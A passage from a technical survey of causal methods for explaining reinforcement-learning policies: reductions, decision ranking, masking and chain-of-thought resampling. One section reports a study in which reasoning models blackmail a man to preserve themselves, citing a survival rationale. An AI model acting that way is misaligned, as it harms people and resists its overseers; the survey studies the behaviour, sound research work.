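Here $\hat P^{(i)}_\tau$ is the distribution from the shifted episodes, $P_H^{(\omega(i))}$ is the distribution from the small model, and D measures how much they differ. Because the loss is an average, it can be low even when the reduction is badly wrong about an unusual combination of shifts.

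*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D and proves that the loss splits into two parts. The first measures whether Z moves as ω predicts. The second measures whether episodes with the same Z have the same distribution of returns, whatever the shifts were. If some shifts lower the return without changing Z, the second part will be large, because Z doesn't capture one of the ways the actions affect the return.

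### Keeping a nonlinear summary readable

A linear τ has one weight for each feature at each time step. It can represent the claim that larger angles at step 50 go with higher returns, but not the claim that angles near zero are good and both extremes are bad. A neural network could represent either, but then the explanation would be as hard to read as the policy. Kekić and colleagues chose a compromise, a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, which are bell-shaped bumps centred on particular values:

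$$\tau(X) = \sum_{j}\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(X_t^j - \mu_{j,t,k})^2}{2\sigma_{j,t}^2}\right)$$

$X_t^j$ is feature j (a state feature or an action) at time t. The centres μ and widths σ are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights w. The bumps for one feature at one time step form a curve that gives each possible value's contribution to Z. The analyst can plot a feature's curves as a heat map, with time on one axis and the feature's value on the other. The map ω has the same form but takes the shifts as its input.

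This form is easy to read because it is additive, but being additive also limits it. τ scores speed and angle separately, so it can't represent that a certain speed is good at one angle and bad at another. ω depends only on the shifts, so it describes the average effect of a push at a certain time over all the situations the agent was in.

A flexible τ can also exploit a weakness in the loss. In practice, D compares only the means, variances and covariances of the two distributions, so a nonlinear map can achieve a low loss with a strangely shaped Z. In one synthetic model, the distribution of Z had several peaks. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a normality penalty:

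$$L = L_{\text{cons}} + \eta\,E_i\!\left[\int |F_i(x) - \Phi(x)|\,dx\right]$$

F_i is the cumulative distribution of Z after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, Φ is that of the standard normal distribution, and η sets the penalty's strength. In their tests, the penalty helped most when the shifts were weak compared with the noise, and otherwise made little difference.

Work on neural networks gives another reason to restrict the maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that an unrestricted map can always align a network with an algorithm. Its experiments tested this even on networks that could not perform the task. An alignment found with an unrestricted map would be weak evidence of how the network works.

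### When the learned cause is unique

If two different summaries fitted the data equally well, we would not know which to believe. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exactly consistent reduction is unique, apart from its scale and an added constant, if the following conditions hold:

- Each state and action equals a function of its direct causes, plus noise, plus any shift. This noise is independent of the noise in the rewards.
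- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. A normal distribution meets this condition, but a uniform one does not.
- Z has some effect on Y.
- Consistency holds for every possible shift of *every* variable that Z summarises.

This result does not guarantee that an exact reduction exists. A second theorem describes a class of systems that have one. In these systems, all the noise is normal, and the target depends linearly on X − f(X), where f(X) is what the direct causes of each state and action predict for it. The target thus responds only to the part of each variable that its causes did not determine. The exact maps are then

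$$\tau(X) = c \cdot (X - f(X)), \qquad \omega(i) = c \cdot i$$

for some list of weights c.

Real agents can easily break these assumptions. In the pendulum task that Kekić and colleagues use, the reward at each step is −θ² − 0.1θ̇² − 0.001A², where θ is the angle from upright, θ̇ the angular velocity and A the torque. The reward depends on the angle itself, whether or not the angle was predictable. The starting angle is also uniformly distributed, and a simulator with deterministic physics adds no noise to later states. Most importantly, the analyst shifts only the actions, but Z also summarises states. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* reports that even linear reductions are no longer unique when some of the summarised variables are never shifted.

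A one-step example shows what can go wrong. Let S be the starting state, e a random part of the policy's choice, and i the analyst's shift:

$$A = S + e + i, \qquad Y = 2A + 3S + U$$

S, e and the noise U are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Now consider two possible causes:

$$Z_1 = 2A + 3S, \qquad Z_2 = 2A - 2S$$

With Z₁, the return is Y = Z₁ + U. Since Z₂ = 2e + 2i, the return is also Y = Z₂ + (5S + U), where the part in brackets is independent of Z₂. Both summaries are therefore exactly consistent for every shift of the action, and both have ω(i) = 2i. Both are also normally distributed, so the normality penalty cannot be used to choose between them. In both, raising the action by 1 raises the return by 2, but S has a weight of 3 in Z₁ and −2 in Z₂. The analyst has to shift S to find out which is right. Raising S by 1 raises the return by 5, as Z₁ predicts, while Z₂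 predicts no change. So when only the actions are shifted, ω can be reliable even though the state weights in τ are not.

Kekić and colleagues tested the theory on 10 randomly generated models, each with nine causes and one target. The loss fell almost to zero and the learned maps converged to the known solutions, which is good evidence that the training procedure works when the assumptions hold. However, the models belonged to the class for which an exact solution exists, the shifts covered all nine causes, and the maps were large neural networks rather than sums of Gaussian kernels. The test therefore doesn't show that the method recovers the right state weights for a policy when only its actions are shifted.

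### Two pendulum policies

In the pendulum task, the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build momentum. Kekić and colleagues trained two policies, A and B. They shifted the torque during the first 75 of the 200 steps and used the total reward from the remaining steps as the target.

For policy A, τ separated two groups of episodes. Pendulums that started at the lower right and swung clockwise had higher returns than those that started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise, which was surprising because the task is symmetric. In their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report average returns of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with an uncertainty of 0.04.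 The difference of about 8 percent is modest but much too large to be sampling error.

The evidence for this bias comes from the varied starting angles, since the shifts in torque cannot change where the pendulum starts. This evidence is causal because the simulator chooses the angle at random, so nothing else can influence both the angle and the return. The fault is in the policy. A mirror-image copy of policy A would do better from the left, so the left side is no harder in itself. It is less clear which part of the movement goes wrong, because the direction of the swing changes with the starting side.

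The finding about policy B did come from the shifts. ω indicated that pushing the torque towards more negative values would raise the return, especially late in the shift period. Recordings of the policy suggested why. It often failed to hold the pendulum upright, let it tip over in the positive direction, and then used positive torque to bring it round in a full turn. Kekić and colleagues conclude that more negative torque at the top would prevent this. The "at the top" part relies on the recordings, because ω does not include the angle. The shifts were small, so the result does not show that a large constant push would help.

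The older linear method produced similar recommendations for policy B, where one direction of torque was simply better. For policy A, it did not distinguish between clockwise and counterclockwise swings, and its weights for the first half of the recorded period had no clear pattern. This comparison supports using the more complex nonlinear maps, at least for policies whose success depends on particular ranges of values.

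### The table tennis robot

The second task simulates a robot arm with four joints, moved by eight air-powered muscles. A ball gun launches balls at the robot, which tries to return them to the centre of the opponent's side. The agent receives a reward only at the end of each episode. If the racket hits the ball, the reward depends on how close the ball lands to the desired point. If it misses, the penalty is the smallest distance between ball and racket during the episode.

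The heat map for the joint that provides most of the swing had two important regions. Episodes had high returns when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low returns when the arm swung forward too early. The maps of the ball's position indicated that balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced closer to the net. The linear method also identified the moments around contact as the most important, but it couldn't distinguish good positions from bad ones at those moments.

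Kekić and colleagues checked the result for hard balls by plotting where 400 missed balls passed the racket. More passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the side towards the outside of the table than on the other. This fits the explanation, since a robot that cannot reach far enough would miss this way. But the plot contains only misses and shows the balls' positions relative to the racket. Comparing the proportion of balls missed on different paths would be a more direct test.

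Shifting the robot's actions cannot change the path of a ball before contact, so the finding about hard balls comes from variation in the launches. If the launches were random, differences in return between them are effects of the launch, but not necessarily of one coordinate, because balls that go wide may also differ in speed or height. The finding about early swings is harder to interpret because the arm's movement depends on both the shifts and the policy's response to the ball. An early swing might cause the miss, or the policy might tend to swing early at balls that are difficult anyway. Repeating the same launch with a delayed swing would distinguish these possibilities.

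Another risk is that τ could rely on when an episode ended. An episode usually ends between steps 90 and 100 if the robot hits the ball, and between steps 125 and 135 if it misses. Kekić and colleagues filled the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros, so zeros at step 110 usually mean that the robot hit the ball. τ could use these zeros to predict a high return, even though they result from the hit. The patterns described above are safer because they concern the time before and around contact.

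### Limits of a single cause

Different faults can look the same when one number represents the whole episode. Suppose one set of shifts makes the arm swing too early, another makes it swing too low, and ω gives both the same value. The small model then predicts the same distribution of returns for both, although one fault may produce many near misses and the other a few very wide misses. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most existing definitions of causal abstraction fail when interventions with different effects map to the same high-level intervention, as in this example. They propose a more general definition that allows for the lost information and test it on images.

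The linear method can learn several causes, using extra terms in the loss to keep them separate. Kekić and colleagues say the nonlinear method could in principle do the same, but they developed it only for one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) presents a method that works without a chosen target. It learns a high-level model with several factors, assuming that many of the detailed variables share the same causes and effects. Saulus and colleagues tested it on simulated systems and on a neural network that does arithmetic. Without a target, such a model might reveal structure that has little to do with the return, but it is also less suited to explaining why a policy fails.

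The method also needs a great deal of simulation. The pendulum data for each policy covered 10 million episodes of 200 steps, or 2 billion steps, whereas training the policy took 1 million steps. Collecting the table tennis data took about 3,400 hours of processor time. A physical robot could not feasibly play that many episodes, so the method finds faults in how the policy behaves in the simulator.

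Images are also difficult, because one heat map per pixel would be too many to read. Kekić and colleagues suggest first using saliency maps or segmentation, which divides an image into objects. Discrete actions need a different kind of shift, because you can't add 0.1 to "left". The analyst could instead shift the numbers from which the policy calculates its probabilities. For a policy that goes left with probability 0.7 and otherwise right, raising the log-odds of "left" by 0.5 would increase that probability to 0.79. Kekić and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to such interventions, but their experiments used only continuous actions.

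## Ranking decisions and pruning the unimportant ones

Small shifts suit numeric actions. For any policy, an analyst can also replace an action altogether and see whether the agent does worse. A driver on an empty motorway constantly makes steering decisions, but carrying on as before would work just as well for most of the journey. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjectured that only a small share of a trained policy's decisions improve on a simple default action, and that many policies are therefore needlessly complex. They developed a way to find those decisions and tested it on a gridworld, pole balancing and 23 Atari games.

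### From replaced decisions to a ranking

Their method borrows spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL) from software testing. Engineers looking for a bug run a program on many tests and record which lines ran in each. The most suspicious lines are those that ran in many failing tests and few passing ones. To apply this to a policy, Pouget and colleagues create failures by replacing some of its decisions:

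1. Choose a default action. In the main experiments, this was to repeat the previous action.
2. Choose a condition for success, such as a return of at least 0.8.
3. Run the agent many times. When it first enters a state during a run, replace the policy's choice there with probability μ. If the agent comes back to that state in the same run, stick to the earlier decision to replace or keep.
4. Mark the run as a pass or a fail.
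5. For each state, take the runs that visited it, and count the passes and failures with the decision replaced and with it kept.
6. Turn the four counts into a score and rank the states.

Waiting for the first visit avoids wasting replacements on states the agent never reaches. The replacements also push the agent into states it rarely reaches under the intact policy, so the ranking can include them. If μ is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, few decisions are tested properly. Pouget and colleagues used 0.2 for the gridworld and the Atari games and 0.4 for pole balancing.

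The ranking is then tested by building pruned policies, which requires no retraining. A pruned policy keeps the original choice in the highest-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. If the ranking is good, the pruned policy should recover most of the agent's return with few of its original decisions.

### The score for one state

Suppose 100 runs visit a certain state, and the outcomes are as follows.

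| Decision in this state | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 35 | 15 |
| Kept | 10 | 40 |

Replacing the decision raises the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.7, a difference of 0.5. Pouget and colleagues don't use this difference. They use four measures from fault localisation, including Ochiai, which dates from a 1957 study of where different soles live, and Tarantula. Let F and P be the numbers of failing and passing runs, with subscript r for runs in which the decision was replaced and k for runs in which it was kept. Then

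$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{F_r}{\sqrt{(F_r+F_k)(F_r+P_r)}} = \frac{35}{\sqrt{45 \times 50}} = 0.74$$

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{F_r/(F_r+F_k)}{F_r/(F_r+F_k) + P_r/(P_r+P_k)} = \frac{0.778}{0.778+0.273} = 0.74$$

This calculation treats a replaced decision as the equivalent of an executed line of code, because replacement is what might cause the failure. *Ranking Policy Decisions* instead labels a *kept* decision as executed. With those labels, this state would score 0.21 and 0.23, while a state where replacement makes no difference, with 10 failures in 50 runs either way, would score 0.32 and 0.50. The ranking would therefore keep useless decisions first and should do worse than a random one. The published results are much better than random, so the printed labels are probably a mistake, but anyone who reuses the formulas should check them against the released code.

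### Is the score causal?

Pouget and colleagues describe fault-localisation measures as correlation-based. This is true in ordinary software testing, because the input affects which lines run and may also cause the failure for some other reason. In the policy experiments, however, a random draw determines whether to replace a decision. Nothing earlier in the run influences the draw, and the draw can't influence whether the agent reaches the state because it happens on arrival. The two groups of runs therefore differ only by chance before the replacement, as in a randomised trial. The difference of 0.5 is an estimate of an average causal effect, with a standard error of about 0.09.

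This is, however, the effect of replacing the action on every visit to the state for the rest of the run. The outcome is the chance of passing, not the return. The agent also takes default actions in a share of the other states, so a decision may matter more or less to it than to the intact policy.

The four counts contain a causal estimate, but the scores calculated from them can rank states differently from that estimate. For example, the agent might mostly reach a second state when a run is already going badly. If 48 of 50 runs fail with the decision replaced and 30 of 50 fail with it kept, the effect is 0.36, smaller than the first state's 0.5. Yet the second state has an Ochiai score of 0.77 and a Tarantula score of 0.87, so both measures rank it first. Ranking by the difference in failure rates would be simpler and have a clear meaning.

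### How much of a policy can go

The table gives, for a selection of tasks, the smallest share of original decisions that recovered 90 percent of the original return in the 2020 experiments. MiniGrid is the gridworld and CartPole is the pole-balancing task. For the Atari games, the return is scaled so that 0 percent is a random player's score and 100 percent is the trained policy's score.

| Task | States kept: SBFL | States kept: random ranking | Steps that use the policy: SBFL | Steps that use the policy: random ranking |
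|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| River Raid | 95% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The share of states counts each state once, however often the agent visits it, so it can differ widely from the share of steps in which the agent uses the trained policy. In Demon Attack, the pruned policy keeps the trained policy's decisions in only a fifth of the states, but the agent visits those states so often that it still follows the trained policy in 98 percent of its steps. Pruning therefore barely simplifies the policy in Demon Attack, whereas in CartPole the agent can repeat its last push in more than three-quarters of its steps.

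*Ranking Policy Decisions* claims in its introduction that pruned policies perform about as well as the originals while taking the default action in most states, "often 90% of the states". The results support "most" for 16 of the 25 tasks, where half the states or fewer were enough to recover 90 percent of the original return. Only Breakout did so with 90 percent of its states pruned. Only four tasks (CartPole, Breakout, Pong and Berzerk) recovered even half the original return with a tenth of the states. For the 19 tasks that recovered 90 percent of the return, the median share of states kept was 40 percent and the median share of steps was 88 percent.

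The figures are also somewhat biased in the method's favor, because Pouget and colleagues used whichever of the four measures worked best at each point and made no such selection for the random ranking. They also compared SBFL with ranking states by how often the agent visits them. The frequency ranking looks good when measured by share of states, since a few common states account for most of an episode, but it did much worse by share of steps in the examples they plot.

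The pruned policies never recovered 90 percent of the return in six games: Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge. They fell short even when they kept every ranked decision, because they took the default action in any state that had not come up during ranking. In Boxing, three-quarters of the states the agent visited were new, and the pruned policy recovered only 30 percent of the return. These failures show that the ranking covered too few states, so they aren't evidence that every decision in Boxing matters.

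The low pass marks may be another weakness. The listed pass mark was zero points for 14 of the Atari games and 75 for Q*bert, where the trained policy averaged 7,620. The ranking finds decisions that help the agent reach the pass mark but, as Pouget and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss those that matter only for scoring above it.

Where the method worked, the rankings made sense. In MiniGrid, states where the agent had to turn scored higher than those where it walked straight on. In CartPole, the policy's decisions mattered most when the pole was close to falling, although the pole was more often near the centre. Pouget and colleagues also compared a CartPole policy that earned the maximum of 200 points with one they had stopped training early, which earned 97. The two policies chose the same action about 64 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time in the top-ranked tenth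 of states. Because most of the disagreement was in lower-ranked states, a list of the most important decisions may not help much in explaining why one policy outperforms another.

### What the default action and the state abstraction change

A decision is important only in comparison with some alternative. Driving straight ahead on a mountain road is vital, but if the default is to repeat the last action, replacing the decision with the default changes nothing, so its score is low. If the default is a random action, the replacement would send the car over the edge, so the same decision gets a high score.

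Pouget and colleagues repeated many of their experiments with random default actions. They judged that the choice of default did not affect their conclusions, since results in most games changed by 10 percentage points or less. But some of their most impressive results got much worse. The share of steps that had to use the original policy to recover 90 percent of the return rose from 22 to 61 percent in CartPole, from 54 to 95 percent in Breakout and from 42 to 96 percent in Pong. Berzerk, Q*bert and River Raid no longer reached 90 percent of the return. Phoenix improved, with the share falling from 97 to 71 percent. So in several of these tasks, much of the simplicity came from having a good default action.

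The ranking also depends on how the analyst groups states. An Atari screen has so many possible images that the agent would rarely see the same one twice, and a state that appears in only a few runs cannot get a reliable score. Pouget and colleagues therefore shrank each image to 18 × 14 pixels with nine levels of grey, and gave all decisions in the same coarse state one score. For Breakout, they also tried a game-specific abstraction that records only the positions of the ball and paddle. The share of states needed rose from 10 to 40 percent, while the share of steps fell from 54 to 41 percent. The shares of states are not comparable because each abstraction divides the game into different states, so the share of steps is a fairer measure.

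Some ways of grouping states work only with certain defaults. In CartPole, the abstraction ignores signs, so poles leaning left and right by the same amount count as the same state. This does no harm if the default is to repeat the last push. If the default were always to push right, it would be good for one lean and bad for the other, so their shared score wouldn't describe either accurately.

### Measuring one decision's effect on the return

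McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replaced the fault-localisation scores with an explicit causal effect. For a policy π that takes action a in state s at step t, the effect is

$$C(s,a) = V_{\pi,a}(s_0) - E_{a' \sim \text{random}}\bigl[V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\bigr]$$

Here $V_{\pi,a}(s_0)$ is the expected return from the start of the episode if the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ and follows the policy at every other step. The formula subtracts the average return when a random action replaces $a$. In the lava gridworld, for example, a policy that always moves up from the middle-left cell gets a return of 4, while moving right instead gives 2.4. If the random action is equally likely to be up or right, the effect is 4 − 3.2 = 0.8. This is half the 1.6-point difference between the two returns, because the random action matches the policy's action half the time.

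McNamee and Chockler compared the two rankings in 2021 on 20 MiniGrid tasks where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Pruned policies based on the causal effect performed comparably overall to those based on SBFL. McNamee and Chockler still recommend the causal version as more direct and easier to interpret. That is reasonable, since an effect of 0.8 points of return is meaningful on its own, unlike an Ochiai score of 0.74. The similar performance is less surprising given that both methods replace decisions at random.

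### Decisions that matter only together

Both methods score decisions one at a time, but pruning removes many at once. Suppose a policy brakes at two points before a bend, and braking at either is enough to get round safely. If the analyst replaces only one of these decisions, the car still gets round, so each has an effect of zero. But if the analyst prunes both, the car crashes. The but-for test failed on the wet road because of the same overdetermination.

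SBFL has an advantage here because it replaces other decisions in the same run. With μ = 0.2, replacing the first braking decision leads to a crash whenever the second is replaced too, so the failure rate rises from 0 to 0.2. This increase shrinks as the policy gets more chances to brake, and is only 0.04 when there are three chances and braking at any one of them is enough to avoid a crash.

Decisions can also depend on each other. If the agent has to pick up a key and then open a door with it, each decision has a large effect by itself, but a pruned policy that keeps only one of them gains nothing. Keeping more decisions sometimes even lowers the return. Pouget and colleagues point out that restoring one decision can send the agent down a new path where the pruned policy still takes default actions and fails.

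*Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2023) ranks groups of states. In one set of trials, the agent keeps only a minority of its decisions and takes a default action in place of the rest, and the method records which decisions it kept when it succeeded. In another set, the default action replaces only a minority of decisions, and the method records which ones were replaced when the agent failed. Principal component analysis, which finds variables that tend to vary together, then picks out groups of states from these records. To score each group, the method runs the policy with the default action in every state outside the group and measures the return.

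This final test would give a high score to either braking decision, since one is enough when everything else is missing. It would still miss a key and a door that ended up in different groups. In the 2023 experiments, the groups did noticeably better than SBFL in two Atari games, Bowling and Krull. Results in the other games were mixed, and in many of them the groups beat either SBFL or the ranking by visit frequency, but not both. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods on each task. Like Pouget and colleagues, they did not study whether the rankings help people understand a policy.

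### Training a network to find dispensable decisions

Another way to deal with joint effects is to search for a whole set of dispensable decisions at once. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent should follow its policy or act at random. The mask looks at the current state and outputs 0 or 1:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} \text{the policy's choice} & \text{if the mask outputs } 0 \\ \text{a random different action} & \text{if the mask outputs } 1 \end{cases}$$

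The original policy stays fixed and simply becomes part of the mask's environment. Let η be the expected return of the original policy and η_m the expected return with the mask. Training aims to

$$\text{minimise } |\eta_m - \eta| \quad \text{with the mask outputting 1 at least a share } c \text{ of the time}$$

Without the condition on c, the mask could output 0 everywhere and match the original return. After training, the importance of a state is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there. In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random just after hitting the ball towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

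Absolute differences are awkward to train on because the masked agent's return may swing back and forth around the target if updates simply raise it when it is too low and lower it when it is too high. Cheng and colleagues limit each update so that the masked return ends up no further from the original return than before. For example, if the original return is 100 and the masked agent gets 90, an update should bring the masked return to between 90 and 110. They prove that the gap cannot grow if each update satisfies conditions of this kind, which include a penalty for changing the mask too much at once. In practice, they use estimates from batches of episodes and a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so the guarantee holds only approximately.

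StateMask needs only the agent's observations and the ability to query its policy. Cheng and colleagues tested it in 2023 on ten tasks, including Pong, StarCraft II and the board game Connect 4, and reported that it identified critical steps more faithfully than earlier methods. *RICE* (2024) simplified the training by using ordinary PPO with a bonus for each step at which the mask outputs 1. Its explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's, and training was much more efficient. In games with several agents, StateMask trains a separate mask for each. *MAGIC-MASK*, a later extension, lets the agents share information about masked states.

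The mask learns which decisions the agent can lose together, so it should not discard both braking decisions before the bend. But it needs to keep only one, and either will do. Two training runs could therefore mark different decisions as critical, and a low score would not mean that the decision was useless. The scores also do not measure effect size, since a decision with a 95 percent chance of being kept might add 2 points of return or 200.

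### Resampling the reasoning of language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and an analyst may want to know which sentences in it determined the answer. There is no obvious default action, since repeating the last word or choosing one at random would ruin the text. Recent methods instead have the model generate the replacement text.

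Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain of thought just before a sentence S and let the model continue from there 100 times. They compare the answers from these runs with the answers from 100 runs that include S. The model often writes much the same sentence again, so they count only the runs in which the new sentence T has a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ differs from } S)\ \|\ p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\bigr]$$

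D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there are only two possible answers, and the model is right 90 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent without it, the importance is 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten difficult mathematics questions that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work influenced the answer most, while calculations had less influence. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had ranked calculations highest. The rankings differ because a plan may lead to the right answer only after many more sentences, so an immediate answer doesn't reflect its influence.

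In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Its expected accuracy fell steadily from the sixth to the twelfth sentence. In the thirteenth, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and accuracy rose sharply. It then reached the correct answer, 19. Forcing an immediate answer gave no sign that the thirteenth sentence was important.

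The model in this experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, learned by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, so it is closer to a surrogate policy than to the original. Bogdan and colleagues also say that their method doesn't fully handle sentences with several sufficient causes, or a model's tendency to correct itself. For example, if the model omits a step but writes it ten sentences later, the step will seem unimportant.

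### Removing an idea for good

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by resampling until an idea stayed out of the text. They applied the method to four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, in a scenario where the model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

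Some of these chains contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". If such statements caused the blackmail, removing them should make it less likely. They disappeared after only one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a change of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations after the fact.

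There is good evidence that these sentences have little influence, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because removing a sentence does not remove whatever led the model to write it. The same study found that a hint about the answer to a question could gradually bias a model's reasoning over many sentences without the model mentioning the hint.

The result for plans also needs care, because the comparison is not fully randomised. To measure the effect of removing an idea completely, Macar and colleagues select the runs in which it never comes back, and this selection depends on what the model wrote after the replacement. Runs that never return to a blackmail plan are largely runs in which the model follows a different plan, so we would expect them to contain less blackmail however much the original sentence mattered.

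The choice of replacement made a large difference here too. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that the model itself had generated as plausible continuations had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail completely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit their reasoning. An analyst who used only handwritten replacements would have concluded that the chain of thought barely mattered.

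### Using the untrained model as the default

For language models, the closest equivalent to a pruned policy takes its default actions from the base model, the version before reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studied models trained with rewards from an automatic check of their answers. It let the base model write the text but inserted the trained model's choice at the small fraction of tokens where the two models' predictions differed most. This was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Inserting a similarly small fraction of the base model's choices into the trained model's text reduced accuracy to the base model's level or below. Accuracy changed gradually in both cases, so the benefit of training came from many separate decisions.

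The number of tokens that must be replaced depends on how they are ranked. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways to choose the tokens. All of them could recover the trained model's accuracy, but ranking tokens by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities required the fewest replacements. Unlike a divergence, this difference has a sign, so it shows whether training made a token more or less likely.

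*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the chosen token at only 1 to 3 percent of positions, mostly where the base model was most uncertain. The new token was always among the base model's five most likely. Uncertainty might therefore be a way to rank decisions with little compute and without replacing any of them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), training an 8-billion-parameter model on only the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens worked about as well as training it on all of them, while training on the other 80 percent worked much worse. This evidence is indirect, because a token that is useful for training may not be one that determines a particular answer.

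The default actions differ too much for the 1 to 3 percent figure to be compared directly with the much higher figures for the Atari games. Repeating the last joystick movement takes no skill, while the base model can already write coherent text and often solves the problem. The base and trained models would choose the same token at most positions, but a random token there could still spoil the answer. The percentage therefore measures how many decisions reinforcement learning changed, and the trained model depends on many more.

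## Dropping inputs and rewriting policies as short rules

Taking default actions in unimportant states leaves fewer decisions to the network but doesn't make the network easier to read. An analyst can also remove observations or controls that the policy doesn't need, or replace the network with a few explicit rules. Sometimes the causal graph is enough to prove that an observation or control is unnecessary. Otherwise the analyst has to remove it and measure the result.

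### What follows from the graph alone

In the gridworld where frost brings both ice and a pale floor, the floor's colour is redundant if the agent can see the ice, because

$$E[G \mid do(a), \text{ice}, \text{colour}] = E[G \mid do(a), \text{ice}]$$

for every action a. A policy that picks the best action for each condition of the ice therefore does at least as well as any policy that also looks at the floor. The graph implies this without any data. The only path from the colour to the return runs back to the frost and then through the ice, which the agent already knows about. If the agent can't see the ice, the colour is useful. In a task with several decisions, the input must also carry no extra information about anything that affects later rewards.

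This proof is about the best achievable return, not any particular network. The policy that chooses its route by the floor's colour depends on a redundant input and would do worse without it. Benefiting from the proof requires training a new policy without that input.

Controls can be redundant too, or even harmful. Bareinboim and colleagues treat the choice of what to observe and what to control as a single problem, which they call mixed policy learning. In their example, there are two variables that the agent can set to 0 or 1, a reward Y, and a hidden coin toss U:

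$$X_1 = \text{a fair coin toss}, \qquad X_2 = X_1 \oplus U, \qquad Y = X_2 \oplus U$$

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The table shows the best expected reward for each choice of controls, and what happens if the reward is X₂ + U instead.

| What the agent sets | Reward X₂ ⊕ U | Reward X₂ + U |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.5 | 1.5 |
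| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With the first reward, setting X₁ to 1 guarantees a reward of 1, because the two effects of the coin cancel out. Setting X₂ breaks its link with the coin, so the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent that always sets both variables will never average more than 0.5, however long it trains.

The graph has arrows from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to Y, and a hidden common cause of X₂ and Y. Two conclusions follow from it, whatever the equations are. Setting both variables is no better than setting X₂ alone, because X₁ affects the reward only through X₂. Setting nothing is no better than the best setting of X₁, because

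$$E[Y] = \sum_{x_1} P(x_1)\,E[Y \mid do(x_1)] \le \max_{x_1} E[Y \mid do(x_1)]$$

These two results eliminate five of the nine possible interventions. The graph doesn't determine whether to set X₁ or X₂, since each is better under one of the two rewards.

For larger graphs, Bareinboim and colleagues give a general procedure. In a graph that contains only the reward and the variables the agent can control, the analyst starts with the reward, adds every variable that shares a hidden cause with it, then adds everything on the way from those variables to the reward. The analyst repeats both steps with the larger group until there is nothing to add. The group's border consists of the variables outside it that directly cause one of its members. Here the group is Y and X₂, and the border is X₁. To check a set of controls, the analyst removes all influences on those controls and finds the border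 again. A set with no redundant members can be the best choice under some equations exactly when this border is the set itself.

A default action still sets the variable, whereas leaving the variable alone lets its usual causes determine it. The proofs also depend on the graph being right. If X₁ shared an overlooked hidden cause with the reward, the analyst would have ruled out setting nothing, which might be the best option.

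### Removing an input from a trained network

Finding out whether a network uses an input takes an experiment. COOL-MC is a tool for such experiments that combines reinforcement learning with probabilistic model checking, which calculates exactly how likely a random system is to reach a given state. The analyst needs a full description of the environment's transition probabilities, and proceeds as follows:

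1. Ask the trained policy for its action in the initial state, and add every state that could come next, with its probability. Do the same for each new state until no more appear. Because the policy fixes every action, the result is a Markov chain.
2. Calculate the probability of an outcome, such as running out of stock within 200 steps.
3. Set all the weights leading out of one input to zero.
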